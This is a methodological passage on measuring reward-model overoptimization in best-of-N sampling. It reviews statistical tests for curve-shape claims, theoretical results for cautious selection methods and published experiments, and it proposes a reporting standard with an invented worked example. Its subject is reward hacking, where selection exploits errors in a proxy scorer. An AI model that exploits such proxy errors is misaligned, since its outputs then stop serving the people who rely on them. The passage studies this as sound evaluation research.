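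| Never falls | Gold reward is never lower than at a smaller N | No point is below an earlier one by more than a stated margin |
| Stays near its peak | Gold reward at the largest N is within a margin of the peak | An equivalence test, with the margin stated in advance |
| Falls less than the baseline | The method's decline is smaller than ordinary BoN's | The difference between the two declines is clearly above zero |

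### Rising at every step

To support the claim that a curve rises throughout, a team subtracts each value from the next one for every prompt, averages the differences across prompts, and calculates a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for each step. All the limits must be above zero. The team does not need to correct for the number of tests, because the claim is supported only if every step passes.

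Few studies could meet this standard. A sweep from N = 1 to N = 512 has nine doublings. If each true rise had an 80% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all nine would pass only 13% of the time. The rises also shrink as a curve levels off, which makes them harder to detect. In the earlier paired example with 500 prompts, the per-prompt differences had a standard deviation of about 25 points. At that spread, a half-point rise needs about 16,000 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, though neighboring values of N usually agree more closely and so would need fewer. A plotted curve is therefore weak support for a word like "monotonically", which Yu and colleagues applied to caution. Studies could more realistically show that gold reward rose over a few long stretches, such as from N = 1 to 16 and from 16 to 512.

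A team can test whether the score at any N is lower than the score at a smaller N by more than a margin, such as 2 points. It can't prove that the curve never falls, because the true curve could always contain a drop too small to detect. The test has to compare all pairs of N values, not just neighbors, since five successive drops of 1 point would each be within the margin but add up to 5. A single real fall refutes the claim that the curve never falls, but ten values of N give 45 pairs, so the test needs confidence intervals that hold for all of them simultaneously.

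### Why a non-significant drop does not prove a plateau

A small study can easily miss a large fall in accuracy, so a slight, statistically insignificant fall between N = 64 and N = 512 doesn't show that the curve has leveled off. The two invented studies below both have a 25-point spread and a 2-point margin.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 | 5,000 |
| Observed fall (points) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
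| Standard error | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 90% interval for the fall | −0.4 to 5.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Significant fall? | No | Yes |
| Plateau within 2 points? | Not shown | Yes |

Study A found no significant fall, but the true fall could be 5 points. Study B found a significant fall, but its data rule out a fall of 2 points or more, so they can still support a claim of a plateau.

An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. To claim a plateau, the team has to reject the assumption that gold reward changes by at least the margin. The team usually calculates a 90% interval for the change and claims a plateau only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided checks, one for a fall and one for a rise, at 5% each. To claim only that gold reward stays near its peak, the team needs only the check for a fall. It should choose the peak's N on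 separate prompts so that noise does not inflate the peak.

If the spread is the same and the curve is truly flat, a team needs about 1,400 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the test at a 2-point margin. If the curve actually falls by 1 point, the team needs about 4,000. Treating a non-significant fall as a plateau favors small studies, because a team with 50 prompts would miss a real 5-point fall about 70% of the time.

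The margin should be small compared with the gain from selection. If BoN gains only 3 points over N = 1, a curve tested with a 2-point margin could lose most of that gain and still pass.

Similarly, a claim that one method declines less than another requires a test of the difference between their declines, not just of each decline separately. Suppose that with 200 prompts, ordinary BoN falls by 5.0 points and a new method by 2.5, each with a standard error of 1.8. Only the first decline is significant, but the two differ by just 2.5 points. If they have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, this difference also has a standard error of 1.8, so the evidence that the new method declines less is weak.

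### Flatness alone is cheap

Choosing one of the N answers at random gives a flat curve. Every answer comes from the same model, so the expected gold reward is the same at every N, however bad the scorer is. The curve therefore never falls, stays at its peak, and falls less than any baseline that declines. The only one of the four claims it fails is that it rises throughout.

Many selection methods have a setting that moves them towards random choice, such as a large λ in soft best-of-N. A method can also reduce its decline by sometimes ignoring the scores. In an invented example, ordinary best-of-N peaks at N = 16.

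| Method | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 512 | Fall after N = 16 | Gain over N = 1, at N = 512 | Gain over tuned BoN, at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BoN | 60% | 72% | 64% | 8 | +4 | −8 |
| Random choice | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| BoN half the time, random otherwise | 60% | 66% | 62% | 4 | +2 | −10 |
| BoN on the first 16 answers only | 60% | 72% | 72% | 0 | +12 | 0 |

The half-random method halves the decline, but it is less accurate than ordinary BoN at both N = 16 and N = 512. The last method stays flat at the highest accuracy in the table, but it is just BoN at the tuned N, with up to 496 additional answers that go unused.

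A claim of robustness therefore also needs the method's gain over N = 1 and its gain over BoN at tuned N. The first is near zero if the method hardly selects at all, and the second is zero or negative if the method does no better than BoN with fewer samples.

### What "scaling-monotonic" guarantees

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) introduces a selection method called InferenceTimePessimism and claims on theoretical grounds that it is scaling-monotonic, meaning that its performance does not degrade as N increases.

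#### Regret and coverage

Their theory concerns one prompt at a time and uses three quantities. Here we take rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

- **Regret** is the average true reward of a comparator minus that of the selection method. The comparator is a better way of answering the prompt, such as always answering correctly.
- **Reward-model error**, ε², is the mean squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the model's ordinary answers.
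- **Coverage**, C, is the average, over the comparator's answers, of how many times more often the comparator gives an answer than the model does. If the model is right 4% of the time and the comparator draws only from those correct answers, C is 1/0.04 = 25. A high number means that the model rarely writes the answers that the comparator gives.

For any selection method, there is a problem with coverage of at most C on which regret is at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 25 and ε = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.025.

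For BoN, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough relative to C,

regret ≲ C·log(1/ε²)/N + √(Nε²),

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because BoN can return a given answer up to N times as often as the model writes it. The mean squared error among selected answers can therefore be up to Nε², and the average error up to √(Nε²). With ε = 0.02, this term is 0.2 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the whole reward scale, at N = 2,500.

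When N passes some threshold, the second term is larger than the first. Even at the N that balances them, the bound is roughly (Cε²)^(1/3), compared with √(Cε²) for the best possible method, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the example, these are 0.22 and 0.10.

They also prove that BoN's regret can be this high. For any sufficiently large N, there is a problem on which it is about √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors. The problem can differ with N, so this result does not predict that any particular curve will fall.

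#### How the method limits selection

InferenceTimePessimism has a setting β, and a larger β makes it more cautious.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over the answers equals 1.
3. Use max(0, (score − c)/β) as each answer's weight, so answers below the cutoff get no weight.
4. Go through a batch of N answers in turn, accept each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

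The accept-or-reject step, called rejection sampling, uses a fresh batch in the theory but reuses the first batch in the experiments. The weights determine the target probabilities for the four answers to the train question.

| β | A (score 0.2) | B (0.4) | C (0.7, correct) | D (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 16% | 34% | 47% |

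With many samples, these weights approximate the distribution that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence. This divergence is half the average of (r − 1)² over the model's answers, where r is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The squaring heavily penalizes large boosts to any single answer, so for small β the weights never go much above 1/β, and adding samples does not keep making the selection stronger. BoN, by contrast, can boost an answer by a factor of up to N.

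#### What the theorem promises

Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the guarantee is

regret ≲ √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

The right-hand side does not contain N, so Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(Cε²), the best possible rate. In the example, β is 0.004 and each term is 0.1.

The theorem gives a lower bound on gold reward, but the curve can still fall towards that bound. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that performance may decline with N if the method initially does better than the bound. If the bound were 55%, accuracy could rise from 60% to 75% and then fall to 58% without violating the theorem. The theorem therefore establishes none of the four claims about a measured curve.

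A team also cannot calculate the floor, because C, ε and the constant factor are unknown. In the example, the three terms add up to 0.3, so a constant of 3.4 would leave no guarantee. Random choice also has a floor that does not depend on N, so the theorem's main contribution is that, with the right β, the floor is about as high as any method can guarantee.

#### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested four language models with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The gold reward was whether the final answer was correct. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled them for N up to 8,192.

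In their main plot, which uses GSM8K and the small OASST reward model, BoN's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method's kept rising. They describe the other curves as "essentially monotonic", but report that they usually had to tune β to avoid overoptimization entirely. With a small β, accuracy dipped slightly, because their code fell back on ordinary BoN whenever the new method accepted no answer.

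Their tables compare the new method at its best β with BoN at N = 8,192. Across 44 combinations of language model, reward model and test set, the new method scored higher in 28, BoN in 15, and they tied in one. The result depended heavily on the reward model. The counts for each are below, from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | New method higher | Tie | BoN higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 1 | 0 |
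| Gemma-RM | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-RM | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| ArmoRM | 4 | 0 | 7 |

With OASST, BoN at N = 8,192 was worse than no selection in 9 of 11 cases, so there was a failure that a better method could prevent. With the other three reward models, BoN was better than no selection in every case. The Mistral-7B results, given as relative changes in accuracy compared with no selection, show how large the differences could be in both directions.

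| Test set | Reward model | New method, best β | BoN, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| MATH | OASST | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| MATH | ArmoRM | +91.4% | +102.1% |

Both GSM8K differences are more than four standard errors, even without pairing. To explain the loss with ArmoRM, Huang and colleagues point to a GSM8K prompt on which ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every wrong one. BoN with enough samples would always be right on that prompt, so caution only makes the method choose worse answers.

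The tables give BoN's results only at the largest N, so the 28 wins do not show how often the method beats BoN at its best N. Tuning N can only raise BoN's result, so the method beats tuned BoN in at most 28 of 44 cases, and probably far fewer. Huang and colleagues themselves describe the two as similar when N is properly tuned. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, say that tuned BoN mostly did better in those experiments, either in accuracy or by needing fewer samples. Block is an author of both papers.

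The theory predicts this result, since BoN at a well-chosen N already achieves nearly the best possible rate when answers are either right or wrong. InferenceTimePessimism might show a clearer advantage with a finer-grained gold reward, such as the correctness of a whole proof. Huang and colleagues tried one open-ended test, AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 128 questions and five repetitions were too few to distinguish the methods.

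### A different measure of success

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about BoN under different assumptions. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. They measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers incorrectly. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error ε², but it doesn't change how often the scorer misranks pairs or which answers BoN selects.

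Under these assumptions, BoN at tuned N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This is because the worst cases for average reward involve rare answers with very high true reward. Missing such an answer can greatly reduce the average reward but barely changes the win rate, because a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than their alternative on win rate.

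The two papers use different measures of quality and error, so they do not contradict each other. For right-or-wrong answers, the measures of success are equivalent, and both papers find tuned BoN close to optimal. A team that measures accuracy therefore has little theoretical reason to expect a large gain over tuned BoN.

BoN can still overoptimize under the new assumptions, and its error bound grows with N. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws N answers and chooses one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 16 and N = 512, it chooses from the top 32. As N grows, the average proxy rank of the chosen answer levels off at 1 − 1/(2M), which is 0.969 for M = 16. Ordinary BoN has the same average rank at N = 31.

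They write that this variant "provably eliminates reward-hacking". The theorem gives a bound that does not get worse with N, but the curve itself can still fall. When N is no larger than M, the variant is identical to ordinary BoN. In the programming tests by Gui and colleagues, accuracy with one reward model peaked at N = 2, so the variant with M = 16 would show the same fall from N = 2 to N = 16. A team therefore has to tune M, just as it would tune N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary BoN to remain the dominant method when users do not need a curve that holds up at large N.

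### Claims for other methods

#### Ensembles

Early work on preventing overoptimization combined the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues concluded that such ensembles help mitigate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but that some reward hacking remained because the members shared errors. These results support the claim that ensembles make the curve decline less, but not that they keep it flat.

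#### Smoothing

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tests soft best-of-N on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with N up to 256. The gold reward is an LLM judge's harmlessness score. With a weak reward model, this score declined at large N under ordinary best-of-N, and soft selection reduced the decline. But the choice of reward model mattered far more than the smoothing. The plotted scores range only from about 0.48 to 0.52 with the weak model, while the plot for a strong one extends from 0.50 to 0.85.

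The paper's theory gives conditions under which soft best-of-N has a smaller upper bound on regret than BoN. A smaller upper bound does not imply smaller regret, so this explains why smoothing might help but does not prove that it does. If the proxy has no error, BoN has the smaller upper bound.

#### Adapting to the tail of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the best selection strategy depends on how heavy the tail of the reward distribution is. They adjust the strength of selection for each prompt by estimating tail heaviness with the Hill estimator, a standard measure, and then choosing a rule between BoN and more cautious selection.

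In the tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted where a cap on N would help. A convincing test of Best-of-Tails would therefore compare it with a single fixed setting tuned on the same labeled prompts.

#### Discarding rare answers

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where the user may submit up to k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. Its method groups the N samples by final answer, discards answers whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and returns the k remaining answers with the highest average proxy reward. The threshold removes rare answers that the proxy reward overrates, but the method only works when samples can share a final answer.

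They also call their method scaling-monotonic, but they define the term differently. For any tolerance, regret must stay within it at every sufficiently large N, provided the reward model's error is small enough. Random choice fails this definition because its regret stays high even with a perfect reward model. But a method can satisfy the definition and still get worse as N grows. With a tolerance of 5 points, for instance, regret could rise from 1 point to 4.

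Di and colleagues varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME 2024 competition problems, using an exact-answer check. They report that BoN tended to get worse as N increased, while Best-of-Majority beat it from N = 200 and "does not decrease significantly". A non-significant drop is not enough to establish a plateau. The 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so if they used just those, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

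The threshold also varies along the curve, from 1.5% at N = 100 to 0.5% elsewhere. At N = 100, a single answer makes up 1% of the samples, so the lower threshold would have removed nothing. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means the first step of the curve combines a change in N with a change in the method.

#### Soft selection for a robot arm

In the robotics experiment, Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-N at N = 75 with four levels of sharpness (1/λ). The table gives the settings they highlight for each type of simulator error. Without selection, the arm finished safely in 43.8% of runs and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

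| Simulator error | Safe completion, BoN | Safe completion, soft | Violations, BoN | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (sharpness 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (sharpness 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions (sharpness 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection helped modestly, and no single setting was best on both measures for every type of error. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so the gains of about 4 points in safe completion are roughly 1.5 standard errors if the runs were independent. Khattar and colleagues picked these settings after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the gains. N was fixed at 75, so this comparison cannot show whether soft selection would change the shape of the curve.

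Two of the soft results are higher than the 49.8% that ordinary BoN achieved with an error-free simulator. This could be noise, or soft selection could help for a reason unrelated to simulator errors, since even the error-free score covers only the next five steps. Running soft selection with the error-free simulator would help distinguish these explanations.

Khattar and colleagues also changed the relative weights of safety and task progress in the score. On one group of tasks, ordinary BoN's safe completion had fallen from 82% to 70% between N = 30 and N = 75. With the new weights, it rose from 80% to 86%. But each figure comes from only 50 runs, and they had chosen the group because its decline was unusually strong. They then compared the old and new weights under soft selection, on 57 cases that they had not used to fit the weights. The new weights raised safe completion only from 52.3%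 to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and worsened both safe completion and violations when it responded too weakly.

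## A reporting standard and a worked report

To judge a claim that a selection method resists reward hacking, a reader needs to see the method's overoptimization curve and know how it was measured. The table below lists a proposed minimum for papers that make this claim. Readers can't assess the claim without the essential items, and the desirable items help others check or reuse the result. The earlier sections on curve shapes, the gold reward, the range of N, estimation, summary figures and shape claims explain the reasons for these items.

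| Item | Status | Minimum to report | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | Essential | What it measures, and how it treats answers it cannot read | What a rise or fall in the curve means |
| Independence | Essential | Any base model, training data or annotators it shares with the proxy | Whether both rewards favor the same bad answers |
| Proxy quality | Essential | Model, version and ranking accuracy among answers to the same prompt | Which other scorers the result might apply to |
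| Range and grid | Essential | Every N tested, and the rule for stopping | Whether ordinary BoN had a chance to fail |
| Pool and estimator | Essential | Answers per prompt, formula and treatment of ties | How noisy the right end of the curve is |
| Intervals | Essential | Number of prompts, and paired standard errors over prompts | Whether a difference is larger than noise |
| Proxy and gold curves | Essential | Both curves for every method | Whether a flat curve comes from weak selection |
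| Peak, final and tuned accuracy | Essential | All three for every method, plus accuracy at N = 1 | Whether the method beats drawing fewer samples |
| Tuning budget | Essential | Labeled prompts and settings tried for each method | Whether the gain comes from extra tuning |
| Shape claim | Essential | The exact claim, its range of N and a margin set in advance | What result would have counted against it |
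| Compute | Desirable | Answers drawn and scoring passes per prompt | Whether the gain is worth its cost |
| Per-answer scores | Desirable | Proxy and gold reward for every answer in the pool | Whether another estimator or margin changes the result |

### What a small laboratory can do cheaply

A team can calculate most of these items from scores and labels it already has. Releasing the scored pool is the most useful step that takes little effort. For the pool of 256,000 answers in the earlier examples, a file with only a prompt number, a proxy score and a gold reward for each answer is about 5 megabytes. With that file, anyone can redraw the curve, try a different margin or recalculate the intervals.

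The file should keep scores at full precision, because rounding creates ties. It should also include and flag answers that reached the token limit, so that others can see how often answer extraction failed.

A lab that can't run a long sweep can limit its claim to the range it tested, for example "neither method declined up to N = 64".

### An invented example

Suppose a team compares ordinary BoN with a new selection method on 1,000 math problems. All the numbers in this example are invented. The gold reward is whether the final answer is correct. The difference between any two accuracies, paired by problem, has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

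| | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 512 | N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BoN | 62.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| New method | 62.0% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 72.9% |

A misleading abstract could read:

> Best-of-N sampling suffers from reward hacking when N is large. Our selection method is 12.4 points better and shows no reward hacking, even with 4,096 samples.

The 12.4 points are the difference between the new method's best result (73.4%) and BoN's worst (61.0%). Other comparisons lead to very different conclusions.

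| Comparison | New method minus BoN (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New method at N = 512, BoN at N = 4,096 | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 |
| Both at N = 4,096 | +11.9 | 10.3 to 13.5 |
| Each at its observed best N | −0.6 | −2.2 to 1.0 |
| Both at N = 64 | −1.0 | −2.6 to 0.6 |

The gain of 11.9 points at N = 4,096 is real, but nobody who had tuned N would run ordinary BoN there.

"No reward hacking" is too vague to test. The data do not show that the new method's accuracy rises throughout, since it gains only 0.4 points from N = 64 to N = 512 and then loses 0.5. They do support a plateau from N = 64 onwards if the team chose a margin of 2 points in advance. The 90% intervals for the changes between the last three points are:

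- N = 64 to 512: −0.9 to 1.7 points
- N = 512 to 4,096: −1.8 to 0.8 points
- N = 64 to 4,096: −1.4 to 1.2 points

All three lie within 2 points of zero. With a margin of 1 point, the claim would fail.

The data also show that the new method declines less than BoN. Between N = 64 and N = 4,096, BoN loses 13.0 points and the new method loses 0.1, a difference of 12.9 points. Its standard error is at most 1.6 points, because it combines two paired differences with standard errors of 0.8 each, so the difference is at least eight standard errors.

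A sound abstract could read:

> With the reward model we tested, best-of-N accuracy peaks at 74.0% with 64 samples and falls to 61.0% with 4,096. Our method stays within 2 points of its N = 64 accuracy at both larger values of N. Best-of-N with 64 samples matches or slightly exceeds our method's best result (74.0% against 73.4%) with one eighth of the samples. Our method therefore helps users who cannot tune N by limiting the accuracy lost when N is too large. We chose the best N for each method from the test results, so these values still need to be confirmed on validation prompts.

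#### Confirming both values of N

The team should confirm both choices before publication and then replace the last sentence with the tuned results. This should be easy for BoN, because if the measured accuracies are close to the true ones, the team would choose N = 64 more than 90% of the time using 200 validation problems.

The new method's last three results are so similar that noise would largely determine which one looks best. Their average, 73.1%, is probably a better estimate of the method's tuned accuracy than 73.4%. The team could also run the new method at N = 64, where it would need no more samples than BoN but its measured accuracy would be 1 point lower.

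For someone who can't tune N, the value of the new method depends on the alternative. The gain over BoN at N = 4,096 is large. But a cautious user could fix BoN at N = 8 without any labels and get 71.0%. The new method at N = 64 would add 2.0 points to that and require eight times as many samples.

#### The rest of the worked report

The remaining items fit into a short table, again with invented entries.

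| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gold reward | Match with a reference answer; unreadable answers count as wrong (2% of BoN's selections at N = 1, 3% at N = 4,096) |
| Independence | No test problems or reference answers in the reward model's training data |
| Proxy quality | A named public reward model; ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time |
| Range and grid | Five values of N, all set in advance |
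| Pool and estimator | 8,192 answers per problem; average over all subsets; tied answers share their weight |
| Proxy curve | Average proxy rank at N = 4,096: above 0.999 for BoN, 0.97 for the new method |
| Tuning budget | None so far; 200 labeled validation problems planned for both methods |
| Compute | One scoring pass per answer for both methods; about 460 GPU hours for the pool |
| Per-answer scores | 8.2 million rows, about 160 megabytes |

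On the proxy curve, BoN reaches an average rank of 0.97 at about N = 32, so the new method's plateau may just reflect a cap on how strongly it selects. The team could test this by calculating BoN's accuracy at N = 32, which it left out of its grid. If it is about 73%, weaker selection would explain most of the new method's apparent robustness.

### Existing checklists

Several reporting checklists already cover parts of this standard. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) reports that many medical journals require authors to follow one. It describes TRIPOD-LLM, which has separate items for different kinds of language-model study, and notes that such checklists are also useful when designing a study. A checklist would also help in designing an overoptimization study, because the team has to choose the grid, the stopping rule and the margin before it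 sees any results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. Its minimum requirements include the sampling strategy, prompt design and any resource limits. N and the pool size would fit under these headings, but the proxy, the tuned N and the claim about the curve's shape would need new items.

Even ordinary benchmark scores can lack basic details. *EvalCards* (2025) examines what a reader can learn from the public documentation of three models, including Gemini Flash 2.0. One of the resulting cards lists a score of 77.3 on a general-knowledge test but gives the metric as "N.A."

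#### Formats for sharing results

A standard also needs a common file format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for evaluation results, along with a public database. The paper illustrates the need with the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. That 14.9-point gap is larger than the 12.4 points in the misleading abstract.

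Their format has fields for generation settings, standard errors and confidence intervals, and an optional companion file for individual answers. The invented example could use ten records, one for each combination of method and N, with separate entries for proxy and gold reward. Items without a field, such as the margin, could go in a section for additional details.

Batzner and colleagues require very few fields so that older results are easy to include. A record could therefore pass their automatic checks and still omit most of the essential items, so the standard would need its own stricter check.

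*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a similar format centered on individual test questions. Its database, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each response can have several scores, so a team could store proxy and gold rewards side by side.

### Public scored pools

Some teams have already published pools large enough for long sweeps. *Monkey Business*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, contains the answers from their study *Large Language Monkeys*. It has 10,000 answers per model to each of 525 mathematics and programming problems, with two to 13 models depending on the problem set. Every answer has a correctness label, so another team only has to add proxy scores.

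*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* applied six reward models to this collection, which required about 173 million scores. If a public file paired such scores with the correctness labels, a small lab could calculate overoptimization curves up to several thousand samples without running any model.

The collection has many answers per problem but relatively few problems, including 127 from GSM8K. If the per-problem differences had the same 25-point spread as in the earlier examples, a paired difference would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and a study would often miss falls smaller than about 6 points. A team planning a new pool has to decide whether it needs precision or a wide range of N more. Spreading the same number of answers across all 1,319 GSM8K test problems would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points but leave only about 960 answers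 per problem, enough for reasonably precise estimates up to about N = 240.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) provides another collection, with 960 answers from each of four language models to each of 200 prompts, or 768,000 in total. The original paper used scores from two reward models, while *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* used three sets of scores from the released data. The prompts come from general assistant datasets, so an exact-answer check would not work for most of them. A team could select answers with one reward model and evaluate them with another, but it would have to check whether the two models share errors.

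Scoring a pool can also take less compute than it used to. In *Weaver*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined several weak verifiers, then trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combination. The small model kept up to 98.7% of the combination's performance and reduced verification compute by up to 99.97%. They also released their datasets and models.

### Objections to the standard

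#### Cost

A small team may not have enough compute for a long sweep. The pool in the invented example would take about 460 GPU hours at the rate Coste and colleagues achieved, and larger language models would take longer. But most of that time goes to generating and scoring the answers, which any curve of that length requires. The standard mainly adds calculations, labels for validation prompts and documentation.

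Public pools can remove the need to generate answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* covers 24 combinations of a language model, a reward model and a dataset without generating or scoring any new answers or using a GPU. Its simulations took about 8,800 CPU core-hours because they tested thousands of settings for adaptive methods. An ordinary BoN curve takes far less compute because the exact formula needs no simulation.

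*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar point about releasing data. The model responses already exist, so the extra work is converting, checking and uploading them. The paper acknowledges that maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort from the community. Individual laboratories should not have to do that work alone.

#### Test questions leaking into training data

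Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' scores misleading. The same paper suggests restricting access to verified users, keeping some questions private or delaying release. For an overoptimization curve, it is simpler to publish only the prompt numbers, proxy scores and gold rewards, because other researchers can recalculate the curve from these. They would need the text of the questions and answers only to try a new scorer or look for extraction errors.

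#### Page limits

Conference papers have little room for methodological detail, but the main text needs only the curves, the summary figures and the exact claim. The rest can go in an appendix or a data file. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also saves space by letting authors state some settings once for several evaluations. A page limit is not a good reason to publish the misleading abstract in the example, since the sound one is only about 90 words.

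#### Tasks without a gold reward

For tasks with no correct answer to check, such as giving advice or writing fiction, a team can still ask people to compare answers at a few important values of N. For 500 prompts, it could show raters the answers selected at N = 64 and N = 4,096 in random order and ask which is better. These comparisons would cost $150 at the 30 cents each that Dubois and colleagues paid, and would have about an 80% chance of detecting a decline if raters preferred the N = 64 answer 56% of the time. This is too little data to draw a curve, but it directly tests for a large drop in quality.

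The team should also explain in what sense its evaluation is independent. Wahi points out that new prompts and new evaluators address different problems. New prompts can reveal that a system has memorized particular cases, but if the same judge scores the responses, the judge's general biases remain. A second judge helps with those biases, but it does not show whether the result holds for other kinds of prompts.

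Claims about sampling efficiency need no gold reward, because proxy scores are enough to support them. For example, *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* reports that its adaptive method reached the same target as BoN with 15% to 35% fewer samples, a figure calculated from reward-model scores. A team that has only proxy scores and cannot obtain an independent evaluation can publish this kind of result, but it should not claim that its method resists reward hacking.
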